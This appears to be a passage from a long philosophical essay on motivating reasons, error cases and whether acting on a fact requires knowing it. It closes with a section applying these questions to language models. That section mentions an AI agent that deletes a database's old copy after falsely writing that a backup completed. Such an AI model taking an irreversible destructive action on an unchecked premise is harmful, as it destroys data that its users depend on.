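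If belief enables a fact to be someone's reason, she probably has to be able to use that belief in her reasoning. Cunningham, in *Susanne Mantel's Determined by Reasons*, imagines that Cassidy is so ashamed of breaking promises that she represses her beliefs about having made them. Her analyst has told her that her right eye twitches whenever she has such a belief. One day it twitches, and she finds a lunch date in her diary, infers that she must believe she promised to go, and goes. Mantel's account allows that Cassidy goes for the reason that she promised, because her competence can respond to a reliable sign of the belief instead of the belief itself. Cunningham doubts this, since Cassidy can't use the repressed belief in her reasoning. A non-psychologist can agree that the belief must be available for reasoning without holding that the belief itself is the reason.

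Belief may be too important to be a mere enabling condition. Mary's plans depend on where she believes John is, not on where he actually is. She still goes to London if he leaves without her hearing of it, and she cancels the trip if he stays but she comes to think he has left. We usually take the cause of something to be what it varies with and treat the rest as background, and by that standard the belief is the cause.

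Opponents of psychologism can accept this, just as they can accept Davidson's claim that beliefs cause actions, because they want to explain why Mary thought going to London was worthwhile. She has to believe any consideration she acts on, so mentioning that she believes it adds nothing to that explanation.

### Propositions or states of affairs

Non-psychologists also disagree about what kind of thing an agent's reason is. A proposition is something true or false that a person can believe or assert. A state of affairs, such as John's being in London, is a way things are or might be, and it obtains or fails to obtain rather than being true or false. On the usual view, propositions are abstract and are true when the corresponding states of affairs obtain. The word "fact" can mean either a true proposition or a state of affairs that obtains. According to the encyclopedia, T. M. Scanlon, Alvarez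 and others identify the facts that are normative reasons with true propositions, while Dancy and Mantel think that such reasons must be concrete.

Morganti and Tanyi's *Can Reasons Be Propositions?* (2017) reconstructs and criticises Dancy's case against the view that reasons are propositions. Dancy starts from examples, in one of which someone is ill and her being ill gives you a reason to send for the doctor. Philosophers commonly take a proposition to be either the set of possible worlds in which it is true or an abstract object structured like a sentence. Dancy says that on either account propositions are "too thin or insubstantial" to make an action wrong.

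Morganti and Tanyi turn this into an argument that reasons cannot be abstract. Reasons make actions right or wrong, actions are concrete, and nothing abstract can affect the properties of something concrete. They reply that making an action wrong does not involve causing anything, so a reason might do it even if it is abstract. It is also far from obvious that a state of affairs could cause an action to be wrong.

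Morganti and Tanyi take more seriously a version of the objection that appeals to what people care about. If you help someone after a traffic accident, you care about her injury, not about an abstract object. They agree, but argue that you can reason about her injury only through a proposition about it, and that your reason is the premise you reason from. They give much the same reply to Dancy's further objection that propositions are representations, and that no representation, as such, is a good reason for anything. An opponent can reply that needing propositions to think about reasons doesn't make the propositions reasons. Morganti and Tanyi concede that no conclusive argument decides whether reasons are features of a situation that call for action or premises of reasoning. They prefer propositions mainly because of cases in which the agent's belief is false.

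The choice affects which views the normative constraint rules out. If good reasons are states of affairs and motivating reasons are propositions, then propositionalism violates the constraint too. Dancy argues that if reasons are the contents of beliefs, then either those contents are propositions, which can't be good reasons, or they are states of affairs, which requires an outlandish philosophy of mind. Propositionalists can reply that normative reasons are true propositions. They can also accept Mantel's view that correspondence is enough, which makes her reply at least as useful to them as to defenders of psychologism.

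Mantel (2017), in *Worldly Reasons*, argues that motivating and normative reasons are different things, because we distinguish motivating reasons more finely. Suppose Agnes pours some liquid into a pot because it is water, and she doesn't know that water is H₂O. It seems wrong to say that her reason was that it was H₂O. But the liquid's being water and its being H₂O are the same state of affairs, so they count as only one normative reason for pouring it.

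Littlejohn is wary of drawing conclusions about what reasons are from sentences like these. It sounds right to say that Perry White was never in any danger because Clark Kent was Superman, but wrong to say that he was never in any danger because Clark Kent was Clark Kent, even though both names refer to the same man. Nobody would infer that something in a mind kept Perry White safe. If explanations in general are this sensitive to wording, the contrast between "water" and "H₂O" can't show that Agnes's reason was a proposition rather than a part of the world.

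## What the reason is when the belief is false

If the woman at the party is right about the timetable, critics of psychologism can say that her reason for leaving is the fact that the last train goes at eleven. If the timetable has changed, there is no such fact, but she leaves just the same. Philosophers call this an error case. Critics of psychologism agree that even here her reason isn't her state of believing, but they disagree about what it is, and some conclude that she doesn't act for a reason at all.

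### Four claims that can't all be true

Othello's case shows exactly where the difficulty lies. Each of these claims is plausible on its own:

1. Othello killed Desdemona for a reason.
2. If he killed her for a reason, his reason was that she had been unfaithful.
3. The reasons for which people act are facts.
4. Desdemona had not been unfaithful.

These four claims cannot all be true: he acted for a reason, his reason was that she had been unfaithful, reasons are facts, and she had not been unfaithful. Any three of them are consistent, so giving up one is enough to resolve the conflict.

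Everyone in the dispute accepts that Desdemona was innocent. Defenders of psychologism think Othello's reason was his belief that she was unfaithful, rather than her infidelity. Maria Alvarez denies that he acted for a reason. Propositionalists and Jonathan Dancy deny that reasons have to be facts, although Dancy thinks of reasons as states of affairs and not as propositions.

Surveys give Dancy and Alvarez conflicting labels. Freitag's *Reasons and ‘because’* lists Dancy as a factualist and Alvarez as a propositionalist, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Dancy among the propositionalists and gives Alvarez's view as a factualist's reply to error cases. Their own texts support the encyclopedia on whether reasons have to be facts. Alvarez (2016) calls her view "Factualism" in *Reasons for action, acting for reasons, and rationality* and defines it as the claim that all reasons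 are facts. Dancy, in *Two Ways of Explaining Actions*, allows reasons that are only supposed states of the world. Freitag's labels make better sense as an answer to what sort of thing a reason is, since Alvarez takes facts to be true propositions and Dancy does not. So Dancy isn't strictly a propositionalist either, but he agrees with propositionalists about error cases.

### What psychologism gains from error cases

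Defenders of psychologism have the shortest answer. Othello's reason is his belief, which he has whether or not it is true.

Alvarez objects that this makes the end of the play puzzling. Othello despairs when he discovers that Iago deceived him and Desdemona was faithful. It is still true that he believed she was unfaithful, so if he had taken his believing it to demand her death, the discovery would not have undermined his reason. Alvarez (2008), in *Reasons and the Ambiguity of ‘Belief’*, makes the same point about the cousin who asks for money, saying he needs it for the rent when he really wants a plasma television. When the person who gave it to him finds out, she learns that she acted on something false, but it is still true that she believed him.

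Othello's despair, like Hyman's example of the man who sees his doctor, counts mainly against the view that reasons are facts about the agent's mind. Davidson and Smith can say that Othello despairs because he learns that the belief he acted on was false.

A philosopher might also accept psychologism only for cases of false belief, and say that people who are right act on facts about the world. On that view, if the railway changed its timetable without the woman hearing of it, her reason for leaving would change from a fact about trains to something about her own mind, even though nothing in her thinking had changed.

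Comesaña and McGrath point out in *Having False Reasons* that a defender of psychologism, who thinks reasons are mental states, can still ask whether a belief has to be true to be a reason. Davidson and Smith don't require it to be. Psychologism handles error easily because its defenders let false beliefs be reasons, and its opponents could let false propositions be reasons in the same way.

### Apparent reasons

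On Alvarez's view, Othello acted on an apparent reason, which is something false that an agent takes to be a fact and treats as a reason. An apparent reason is not a reason, just as a fake Vermeer is not a Vermeer. Someone who acts on one has a false belief, and may also be wrong to think that what they believe would favour the action if it were true. Othello makes both mistakes if infidelity never favours murder.

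She therefore has to account for both what moved Othello and what explains the killing. She thinks something false can move people because they take it to be true. If you wrongly believe that it is raining, this will seem to you to favour taking an umbrella, just as it would if you were right. But whatever explains the killing has to be true, so she explains it by the fact that Othello believed Desdemona had been unfaithful.

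It follows that a deceived person who acts on a false belief does not act for a reason, and Alvarez accepts this. It sounds wrong because "for no reason" usually describes someone who acts on a whim, and Othello didn't. She compares his case to that of police who arrest a man because they believe he was seen near the scene of a crime. If the person seen was someone else, she says, the police have no evidence against the man, rather than poor evidence. She holds that it would be true to say they arrested him "on no evidence", though it would be misleading because people also use that phrase for arbitrary arrests.

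It is still a fact, though, that someone told the police the man was there, and that Iago told Othello that Desdemona was unfaithful. A factualist could say that deceived people act on background facts like these. The next group of arguments tests that suggestion.

John Turri thinks that the factualist confuses a bad reason with no reason. People say that a defective knife is "not a knife", and everyone understands that it is one. Alvarez replies with the case of a man who paid £100,000 for what he took to be a Chagall, which a committee of experts declared a forgery. He owned a painting, but not a bad Chagall, and she thinks that false beliefs are related to reasons as his painting is to Chagalls. Her example shows that being a fake is different from being a poor specimen, but it doesn't show which of the two a false "reason" is. The painting isn't a Chagall because Chagall didn't paint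 it, and the two sides disagree about whether truth matters to motivating reasons as authorship matters to Chagalls.

Alvarez's better argument is that Dancy splits the notion of a reason in two, which he criticises other philosophers for doing. He objects to making "reason" mean one thing when we ask why someone acted and another when we ask whether there was good reason to. But only truths can favour an action, so if motivating reasons can be false, some of them could never be good reasons.

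Dancy's normative constraint requires only that a motivating reason be capable of favouring the action. The proposition that the last train goes at eleven would favour leaving if it were true, and a false proposition is the same kind of entity as a true one. So allowing false motivating reasons doesn't split reasons into two kinds of entity, as Dancy accuses psychologism of doing. It does mean that a consideration can still be someone's reason even if it turns out to be false and so doesn't favour the action. Alvarez finds this consequence unacceptable, though it doesn't surprise propositionalists.

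### Do people who are right and people who are wrong act for the same reason?

Drake, in *Motivating Reason to Slow the Factive Turn in Epistemology*, imagines two skaters, Edna and Edmund, on neighbouring ponds. Both keep to the edge, and when you ask why, both say that the ice in the middle is thin. You later learn that the ice on Edmund's pond was fine. He was wrong, but you don't need a new explanation of why he kept to the edge. Drake concludes that Edna and Edmund acted for the same reason.

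A factualist can explain much of this. Alvarez allows that a person who is right and a person who is wrong can act on the same consideration, which is a real reason for the first and an apparent reason for the second. The skaters seem alike because the same thought moved them both. On her view, your sister's news changes only whether you count the thought Edmund acted on as a reason, not how you understand him.

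Comesaña and McGrath try to show that this isn't enough by looking at what makes an action rational. At a party, Bernie can choose between gin and tonic and good Belgian ale. He slightly prefers gin and tonic and reaches for a glass. In one version, the glass contains gin and tonic. In another, the bartender forgot the gin, so it contains only tonic. Bernie seems equally rational in both versions, and the same thing moves him in both.

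They add that you do something rationally only if you have reasons that make it reasonable to do it, and you do it for some of those reasons. If reasons have to be facts, then some fact must move Bernie in both versions and make it equally reasonable in both to reach for the glass.

One candidate for Bernie's reason is the fact that he believes the glass contains gin and tonic. But if he thought aloud, he would say something like "gin and tonic, let's have some", without mentioning his beliefs. The fact that he believes it is also a poor reason to reach for the glass, since it is the gin that favours reaching.

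Another possible reason is the fact that the glass probably contains gin and tonic. But Bernie doesn't think this way either. "It probably contains gin" is also a weaker reason than "it contains gin", so on this view Bernie would be less rational when the bartender had forgotten the gin than when the bartender had remembered it.

That leaves Bernie's evidence, such as what the host implied, the clear liquid and the slice of lemon on the rim. Comesaña and McGrath agree that these facts are reasons to reach for the glass, but they don't think Bernie acts on them. These facts are also weaker reasons than the presence of gin. Bernie knows that the bottles contain good ale. If his only reason to choose the glass were how it looks, his reason to choose the ale would presumably be stronger, and it would be rational to choose a drink he likes less than the one he has good grounds to expect in the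 glass. The evidence could also be false. If the lemon were plastic, Bernie would be no less rational. *Rationality, Appearances, and Apparent Facts* also raises objections to the idea that facts about how things appear make deceived people's responses rational.

Some factualists would say that Bernie is excusable but not rational when he reaches for the tonic. Comesaña and McGrath ask what he should have done instead. His only alternative was to take the ale, and it is hard to believe that a perfectly rational person in his position would have done that.

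Alvarez's better reply is to reject the principle. She suggests that people act rationally when they act on reasons or apparent reasons that make the action reasonable, provided they formed their beliefs rationally. Bernie is then equally rational in both versions, and no single fact has to motivate him in both. She also doubts that someone with one more reason than Bernie must be more rational than he is.

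This defence seems adequate. Anyone who already thinks that only facts are reasons can replace Comesaña and McGrath's "reasons" with "reasons or apparent reasons" and reach the same verdicts about who is rational. The drawback is that the distinction between reasons and apparent reasons then plays no part in judging whether Bernie is rational or in describing what moved him.

Drake draws a more radical conclusion from similar cases. Suppose Edna has told Edmund that the ice is thin, and it looks thin to him. He keeps to the edge, which is rational even though the ice is fine. If the only reason he could give were that it was a lovely day for skating, we would doubt that he was rational, because that does not favour keeping to the edge. Drake infers that rational action requires a good reason. Edmund's only reason is that the ice is thin, so Drake concludes that a good reason can be false.

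Most philosophers think that something false can't favour anything. Drake answers that favouring may be like logical implication, which can hold between falsehoods. "If it is raining, I should bring an umbrella" is true even on a dry day. But that sentence means only that rain would favour bringing an umbrella. When it isn't raining, rain gives nobody a reason to bring one. Propositionalists about motivating reasons don't have to agree with Drake about favouring. They can use Alvarez's account of rationality and say that Edmund's reason would have been a good one if it had been true.

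Comesaña and McGrath face a related problem, because they hold that a false consideration can be a reason someone has. If one reason Bernie has to reach for the glass is that it contains gin, then there seems to be a reason for him to reach, namely that the glass contains gin, and it follows that the glass does contain gin. They reply that "there is a reason" can mean two things. Usually it implies that the consideration is a fact. But it can also mean just that there is such a consideration, true or false, as when people say that there are several explanations of a finding and only one is true. In this weaker sense there is a reason for Bernie to reach, but it doesn't follow that the glass contains gin. Alvarez finds the weaker sense hard to accept, because saying that there is a reason to do something means more than saying that there is a consideration.

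Comesaña and McGrath also have an argument about emotions. Bernie looks at the glasses of plain tonic and says "I'm glad the glasses contain gin and tonic." He can't just be glad that the drinks look like gin and tonic, because he isn't nearly as glad about that. So he must be glad that they contain gin, although they don't. If he had said "I know this is gin and tonic", he would take it back on learning the truth, but he will still insist that he was glad. They argue that if someone is glad that something is so, its being so is among his reasons for being glad, and that false things can therefore be reasons. A factualist can call this an apparent reason for gladness, so the argument won't change anyone's mind. But it does show that a mental state can be directed at something false even when the usual way of reporting the state suggests that the thing is true.

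### Whether something false can explain an action

Drake thinks that much of the support for factualism comes from an argument about explanation. According to this argument, the reasons for which people act explain what they do, and only facts explain anything, so those reasons are facts. *The (Ir)relevance of Truth to Rationality* (Drake 2017) gives the example of a flying baseball, which can't explain a broken window if there was no baseball.

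In *Practical Reality*, Dancy rejected the premise that only facts explain. He held that explanations in terms of someone's reasons are unusual because they are non-factive, meaning they can be true even if what they cite is false. Alvarez quotes him as saying that "a thing believed that is not the case can still explain an action". A speaker might naturally say, "Othello killed her because, as he supposed, she had been unfaithful," adding "as he supposed" to show that they aren't vouching for the infidelity.

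It is unclear how much this wording achieves. If "as he supposed" is only an aside, the sentence still seems to explain a killing by something that never happened. If it is part of the explanation, then the fact that he supposed she had been unfaithful explains the killing, and the explanation is factive. Alvarez agrees with Dancy that we can explain an action by describing how things seemed to the agent without endorsing it, but she denies that what the agent falsely believed thereby explains the action.

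According to Alvarez, Dancy gave up non-factive explanation in a 2014 paper but still held that people can act for false reasons. On his newer view, we explain the killing by saying that Othello did it for the reason that Desdemona had been unfaithful. This whole claim can be true even though she was faithful, and her infidelity doesn't explain anything on its own. Alvarez thinks it sounds almost as paradoxical as before to say that he killed her for the reason that she had been unfaithful, although she hadn't been.

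Drake defends a similar position by distinguishing being an explanation from contributing to one. "His reason is that the ice is thin" explains why Edmund keeps to the edge, and so does "he believes that the ice is thin". Both explanations need the words "the ice is thin", but Drake thinks neither requires the ice to be thin.

This distinction looks sound, because true explanations often include false propositions. A pupil may lose a mark because she wrongly wrote that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The explanation has to include what she wrote, but only the fact that she wrote it has to be true. Similarly, all that has to be true about Othello is that he acted for a certain reason. So the premise that only facts explain is compatible with false motivating reasons, unless we already know that nobody can act for a false reason.

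Alvarez couldn't rely on the argument from explanation in any case, because it depends on the premise that whatever motivates an agent also explains the action. She handles Othello by separating the two. Drake reports that Sandis also separates them but, unlike Alvarez, accepts that motivating reasons can be false. Sandis denies that the false ones explain anything.

### Unger's sentence

Another argument for factualism comes from how people talk about reasons. In 1975 Peter Unger gave the example "His reason was that the store was going to close, but it wasn't", and claimed that anyone who says this contradicts himself. If so, nobody's reason can be something false, because we could never truly report such a reason.

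Many people hear something wrong with sentences that give a falsehood as someone's reason. Alvarez gives the example of Ellie, who pushes you because she wrongly thinks you are stepping on her toes. "Ellie's reason is that you are stepping on her toes, although you are not" sounds paradoxical to Alvarez, while "Ellie believes that you are stepping on her toes, although you are not" sounds ordinary. Alvarez had earlier compared such sentences about reasons with G. E. Moore's paradox, which concerns remarks like "I believe that it is raining, although it isn't". Moore's sentence stops being odd when it is about someone else, but the sentences about reasons stay odd in the third person and, to a lesser extent, in the past tense. Alvarez thinks this is because phrases such as "her reason is that" are factive, as "she knows that" is.

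Comesaña and McGrath agree that such sentences can sound bad but deny that they are inconsistent. Suppose Sally turned down a job because she falsely believed she had another offer, and you know this but your listeners don't. If you tell them "Sally's reason for turning down the job was that she had another offer", you will mislead them, because they will assume that the offer existed. Comesaña and McGrath say that your sentence presupposes the offer without entailing it. Someone who says it normally takes the offer for granted, but the sentence could be true even if there was no offer.

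A factualist can argue that this presupposition comes from an entailment. "It was Sally who rang the bell" presupposes that someone rang the bell, and it can't be true unless someone did. The same goes for "Sally knows that the party is off" and many other sentences. If a sentence about Sally's reason presupposes that there was an offer, the simplest explanation is that it also entails that there was one.

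Comesaña and McGrath answer that the presupposition can disappear, whereas an entailment could not. In their example, everyone in a conversation knows that Sally never had another offer. Some people call her silly, and somebody points out that she thought she had the other job. It then seems fine to reply, "Right, her reason for turning down the job was that she had another offer." A speaker can also take the presupposition back by saying that this was Sally's reason and it made perfect sense, but her source was lying. Nothing similar makes "Sally knows that John broke the vase, but no one broke the vase" acceptable.

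They trace the presupposition to Sally's belief. A statement of her reason entails that she believed she had another offer, and the speaker treats this belief as background. People are usually right about whether they have a job offer, so listeners infer that the offer was real. This also explains why Unger's blunt version sounds so bad. "But she didn't have another offer" contradicts what listeners have just inferred without telling them that Sally was mistaken, whereas "her source was lying" shows them where the inference went wrong. If someone says that a man's reason for hoarding a year's food is that the president is about to unleash a reign of terror, nobody infers that this is true, because people are much less reliable about politics than about their own job offers.

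Alvarez, a factualist, replies that listeners make sense of such sentences by hearing them as what the agent would have said. Timothy Williamson, whom Drake quotes, likewise thinks that philosophers take this kind of talk too literally. People sometimes use "knew" in the same way, as in "he knew she was waiting for him, but the house was empty", and few philosophers conclude from this that someone can know something false.

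Drake answers that the two words differ in meaning. John Hyman, himself a factualist, says that "he knows that it is raining, but it isn't" makes no sense because nobody can falsely know something. That gives a reason to discount loose uses of "knew". Drake finds nothing comparable in the usual definitions of a motivating reason. A consideration can be false and still persuade someone to act, seem to her to favour acting, or serve as a premise when she decides what to do. If someone's reason has to be true, that requirement doesn't come from these definitions.

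Drake also uses James Pryor's comparison between "John's reason was that $p$" and "John's belief was that $p$". The sentences have the same form, and John's belief can be false. But "John's discovery was that $p$" has this form too, and nobody can discover something false, so the form doesn't settle whether "reason" is like "belief" or like "discovery". The comparison is also awkward for propositionalists, because it comes with the reading that Freitag borrowed from Pryor, on which "that $p$" only specifies John's reason. On that reading, Unger's sentence doesn't count against false reasons, but ordinary statements of people's reasons are no longer evidence that reasons are propositions.

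Tim Henning also defends propositionalism on this point. He holds that people who give a reason specify what they take to weigh in favour of the action, and that this can be something false. In *Reasons and ‘because’*, Freitag calls Henning's defence sophisticated but disputes one of its central assumptions.

We can also ask Sally the question that separated gladness from knowledge in Bernie's case. When she learns that there was no other offer, she will take back any claim to have known that there was one. If someone then asks whether the other offer had been her reason for turning down the job, she is unlikely to say that she was wrong about her reason, even though she was wrong about the offer. This favours the propositionalists, but not conclusively, since she might well prefer to answer that she had thought there was another offer.

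## Whether acting on a fact requires knowing it

Sally had no other job offer, so there was no such fact for her to act on. But even a true belief can fail to connect a person with the fact that makes it true.

### Edmund's lucky belief

Hornsby (2007), in *A Disjunctive Conception of Acting for Reasons*, tells an earlier version of Drake's story about the skaters, in which Edmund is right about the ice. A normally reliable friend has told him that the ice in the middle of the pond is dangerously thin, so he keeps to the edge. The ice in the middle does happen to be thin, but the friend had no view about it and simply wanted Edmund to stay out of the middle.

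Edmund's belief that the ice is thin is true and well grounded, and thin ice is a good reason to keep to the edge. Hornsby nevertheless denies that Edmund keeps to the edge because the ice is thin. Edmund's friend would presumably have given him the same warning if the ice had been a foot thick.

Hornsby thinks that an agent must know a fact to act on it. Edmund's case rules out an account that doesn't require knowledge, on which someone acts because $p$ if she acts because she believes that $p$, and $p$ really is a reason for what she does. Edmund meets both conditions without acting on the fact that the ice is thin. He doesn't know that it is thin, for much the same reason that the people in Gettier's 1963 examples lack knowledge despite having justified true beliefs.

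### Hornsby's disjunction

According to Hornsby, if someone acts because she believes that $p$, then either she acts because she knows that $p$, and so acts because $p$, or she acts because she merely believes that $p$. Each "because" introduces the person's reason for acting, not just any cause.

Hornsby is claiming more than the trivial point that everyone who believes something either knows it or doesn't. The words "so that she acts because $p$" add that when someone's knowledge explains her action in this way, the fact she knows is itself her reason. Hornsby doesn't offer the claim as a definition of acting for a reason, which would be circular.

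Her model is John McDowell's account of perception. When it appears to someone that there is a rabbit in front of them, either they can see that there is one or it merely appears so. They may be unable to tell which, but it doesn't follow that they are aware only of appearances even when they see a rabbit.

Hornsby applies both ideas to Maja, who has read a notice about a child's lost rabbit. In one case Maja sees a rabbit and runs towards it, and in the other she hallucinates a rabbit and runs the same way. In both cases she runs because she believes that a rabbit is there. But when she really sees one, we can also say that she runs because a rabbit is there, and that she believes it is there because she sees it. An explanation that mentions only her belief is true, but it leaves out the rabbit and the fact that she sees it.

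A defender of psychologism may reply that Maja's belief explains her running in both cases, and that whether the belief amounted to knowledge is a separate question. Hornsby answers with the example of Sam, who is on his way to Beech Street to meet Ann at a café. Suppose he is going for the reason that Ann is there. Hornsby says he would not be going for that reason unless he knew she was there, so whether he knows is hardly a separate question.

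The answer depends on whether "this" refers to Sam's walking to Beech Street or to his walking there for the reason that Ann is there. If Hornsby is right about Edmund, Sam would not be going for that reason without the knowledge that Ann is there. But he would still be walking there as long as he believed that she was. A psychologist who wants to explain why he is walking there can therefore accept the point.

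Hornsby also argues that we understand explanations that cite beliefs only because we understand how facts can be reasons. We see why believing that Ann is on Beech Street would lead Sam to go there because we see that her being there would be a reason to go. This is plausible, and it counts against any attempt to explain what reasons are without mentioning that something can favour an action. But someone who thinks motivating reasons are mental states can agree that we need to know what would favour an action in order to understand the person who does it, and still say that a belief moved that person.

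Unlike Alvarez, Hornsby thinks a mistaken person can still have a reason. If Ann has given Sam the wrong address, there is no reason for him to go to Beech Street, but he still has a reason to go, and we give it by saying what he believes. On her view, "Sam has a reason" doesn't imply "there is a reason that Sam has".

### Guidance by facts

John Hyman reaches a similar conclusion by asking when a fact can guide someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of a man who bets heavily on Pegasus to win the Grand National because he has a hunch. Even if Pegasus wins, the man was just lucky, and the fact that Pegasus was going to win did not guide his bet.

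This example alone might suggest only that the man needed better evidence, but the encyclopedia adds a case in which the evidence is good. Someone glances at a clock, sees that it shows five, and leaves for an appointment. It is five o'clock, but the clock has stopped. She has a justified true belief about the time, yet the time doesn't guide her, because the clock would have shown five whenever she looked. Her belief matches the facts by luck, as does the made-up claim in case D.

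Hyman builds a theory of knowledge on this idea. *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, by Campbell, explains that for Hyman, knowledge is the ability to use a fact as a reason, rather than a kind of belief. So someone knows that the ice is thin if and only if she can do things for the reason that it is thin, whether or not she is doing so now.

Hyman's claim is only about acting on facts. In a passage Drake quotes, Hyman says he can assume that illness kept a student away from a lecture, and act on that assumption, without believing it. So a premise can be part of someone's reasoning without being a fact that guides her.

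### Locke's fake barns

Dustin Locke argued in 2015 that a fact can guide someone who doesn't know it. He used a kind of example from debates about knowledge. A man drives through an area full of fake barns, façades that look exactly like barns from the road. By chance he looks at the only real one. Many philosophers say he doesn't know it is a barn, because he could so easily have been looking at a façade. But Locke thinks that if the man drives towards it, the fact that it is a barn can still be guiding him.

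Cunningham's *Knowledgeably Responding to Reasons* quotes Locke's version of the Edmund story. Edmund asks his mother about the ice. She inspected it that morning and tells him, correctly, that it is too thin. Unknown to him, aliens who look exactly like her have invaded the house, and any of them would have told him that the ice was safe. He happens to ask his real mother. Locke says that Edmund doesn't know that the ice is thin, but stays off it because it is thin. Nick Hughes had independently used similar cases against Hyman in *Is Knowledge the Ability to ϕ for the Reason That P?* (2014).

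Locke proposes another explanation of what goes wrong in Hornsby's story, which is that someone acts because $p$ only if the fact that $p$ helps to explain why she believes it. The thin ice doesn't explain why Hornsby's Edmund believes that it is thin, but it does explain the belief of the Edmund whose mother inspected the ice. If Locke is right about both cases, his condition fits them better than a knowledge requirement does.

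Cunningham defends the knowledge requirement, first by pointing out that a fact can cause someone to do something without being her reason for doing it. For instance, a climber's nervousness might make her refuse to climb a cliff without being her reason for refusing, even though she regards it as a good reason to refuse. The thin ice might likewise be only a cause of Edmund's staying off the pond, but the cases are only loosely similar. The climber's nervousness bypasses her view of what she has reason to do, while Edmund hears that the ice is thin, takes this to be a reason to stay off it, and does so on that basis.

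Cunningham then compares Edmund with Gordon, who is at a party with a dozen or so glasses of clear, fizzy liquid. Only one contains gin and tonic, and the rest contain a perfect imitation. Gordon can't tell them apart but happens to take the real one. He could easily have reasoned in the same way and drunk the imitation. Cunningham thinks this makes it doubtful that Gordon drinks because the glass contains gin and tonic. He sees no relevant difference between Gordon and Edmund, so he thinks the same doubt applies to Edmund.

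Edmund's case does seem relevantly different from Gordon's, because what Edmund does depends on the state of the ice, although he is lucky to have asked the right person. If the ice had been safe, his mother would have found out and told him, and he would have gone skating. If Gordon's glass had contained the imitation, he would have drunk from it anyway. The man among the fake barns is more like Gordon, because if the thing he saw hadn't been a barn, it would probably have been a façade, and he would still have driven towards it. So Locke's argument is stronger when he uses Edmund's mother than when he uses barns.

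But the closer Edmund's connection with the ice is, the harder it is to deny that he knows it is thin. Cunningham has some sympathy for the reply that Edmund does know, though he doesn't rely on it, and the public may too. In *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments*, Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues asked members of the public about such cases. Participants said that the person knew, though they were less inclined to say so than in ordinary cases of knowledge. Older participants were less likely to attribute knowledge. A survey can't settle what knowledge is, but Locke needs both the claim that the fact guides Edmund and the claim that Edmund doesn't know it, and his case supports the first much better than the second.

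Locke's own condition also has trouble with some ordinary actions. In one of Cunningham's examples, Billy packs a suitcase because he has a flight tomorrow. He believes this because he remembers booking the flight, and tomorrow's flight doesn't explain his belief today. In another, Billy takes the bus to Main Street because all the coffee houses are there. He believes this because he has seen many coffee houses on that street and none elsewhere, and the general fact doesn't explain his belief. Billy knows both facts and seems to act on them, as a knowledge requirement would lead us to expect.

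Letting the belief rest on other facts that make it probable would be a poor remedy. Hornsby's Edmund would then wrongly count as acting on the fact that the ice is thin, because a reliable friend's word makes that probable. Locke suggests a better remedy, that someone can also act on a fact if she has correctly worked out how it is connected with something she perceives or remembers. He imagines Tom, who lives in a flat without windows, sees that his clock shows eight, infers that the sun is up, and gets out of bed. Tom has the connection right, but Edmund has it wrong if he assumes that his friend spoke because the ice was thin.

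Cunningham grants that the amended condition may handle Billy's case. His remaining objection is that it counts Gordon as acting on the fact that his glass contains gin and tonic. But he says in a footnote that we have no determinate intuition about Gordon, so this is a weak reason to reject the condition. In *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat*, a later paper about beliefs, Korman and Locke accept that crude explanatory requirements wrongly exclude beliefs about the future. The amended condition is more complicated than a knowledge requirement, but it remains a serious alternative.

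### Whether psychologists and propositionalists can mark the difference

A psychologist will say that Edna, who knows about the ice, and Hornsby's Edmund, who is right by luck, have the same kind of reason, since each believes that the ice is thin and wants to stay safe. Hornsby claims that such theories cannot say what it is to act on a fact. But Davidson already explains an action by the belief that caused it, and he could add Locke's condition about where the belief came from, or borrow from Mantel and require that the belief be accurate because of the agent's competence, not luck. Either addition would distinguish Edna from Edmund without mentioning knowledge. The thin ice would still not be Edna's reason on Davidson's view, so he would be explaining how a fact can guide her, not how it can be the reason she acts on.

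Drake, a propositionalist, denies that acting on a fact requires knowing it. He imagines a judge, Jerry, who believes out of racial prejudice that Gil committed a crime. Gil did commit it, but the evidence doesn't show this. Jerry gives him the usual two-year sentence. Drake says that one of Jerry's reasons is clearly that Gil did it. In another version, Jerry isn't prejudiced but relies on two normally reliable witnesses who have lied. Drake thinks this makes no difference to Jerry's reason. If a reporter asked Jerry how he knew that Gil was guilty, Jerry could sensibly reply that perhaps he didn't know, but that Gil's guilt was still why he gave the sentence.

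Drake also objects to Hornsby's use of "because", which in its ordinary sense doesn't require knowledge. A skater may keep to the edge because he is afraid of drowning, even if he has repressed the fear and doesn't know about it. If Hornsby means "for the reason that", Drake says, she assumes what she has to prove when she denies that Edmund kept to the edge because the ice was thin. That charge is hasty, since she offers Edmund as an example for readers to judge, and many of them agree with her. But the example still depends on that judgement, which Drake doesn't share.

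They may disagree less than it seems. In his answer to the reporter, Jerry says what he took to justify the sentence, and he doesn't need knowledge to do that. Hornsby can agree that Jerry has this reason, because she allows that people have reasons because of what they merely believe. But she denies that Gil's guilt itself was guiding Jerry.

Drake doubts there is any further difference of this kind. McDowell says that when someone doesn't know a fact, the fact may be a "happy accident" in relation to what she believes. Drake replies that luck can also play a part in knowledge, as when Edmund learns about the ice only because he went out on a whim. But that is luck in finding something out. Once Edmund has inspected the ice himself, what he does depends on how thick it is, which isn't so when he relies on his friend. A propositionalist can accept this difference and describe it in Locke's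 terms, while still holding that Edmund's reason in both cases is that the ice is thin.

Factualists have a harder choice. If the fact that the ice is thin is the lucky Edmund's reason for keeping to the edge, then a fact can be someone's reason without guiding him. If it isn't, he seems to have no reason for doing so. He doesn't have an apparent reason in Alvarez's sense either, because his belief is true.

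## How a false premise arises in a language model, and whether the model believes it

In every version of the skating story, Edmund believes that the ice is thin, and philosophers disagree about what follows from that. But when an AI agent writes that a backup completed and then deletes the old copy of a database, it is unclear whether the agent has a belief at all. The answer depends on what a belief is and on how the agent came to write that sentence.

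### False premises from outside the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's list with information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running the model picks a likely one.

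Attention allows a false statement in a document or a tool result to affect what the model writes later. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines a simple case in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku copies a name from earlier in a text. The text mentions visits to Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", and the model adds "Sally". The researchers found that attention picked out the earlier "Sally" partly because the model had marked it as the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed that mark, the model produced other common names for aunts. This mechanism does not depend on whether Aunt Sally exists. In case B, the agent presumably takes "success" from the log in a similar way.

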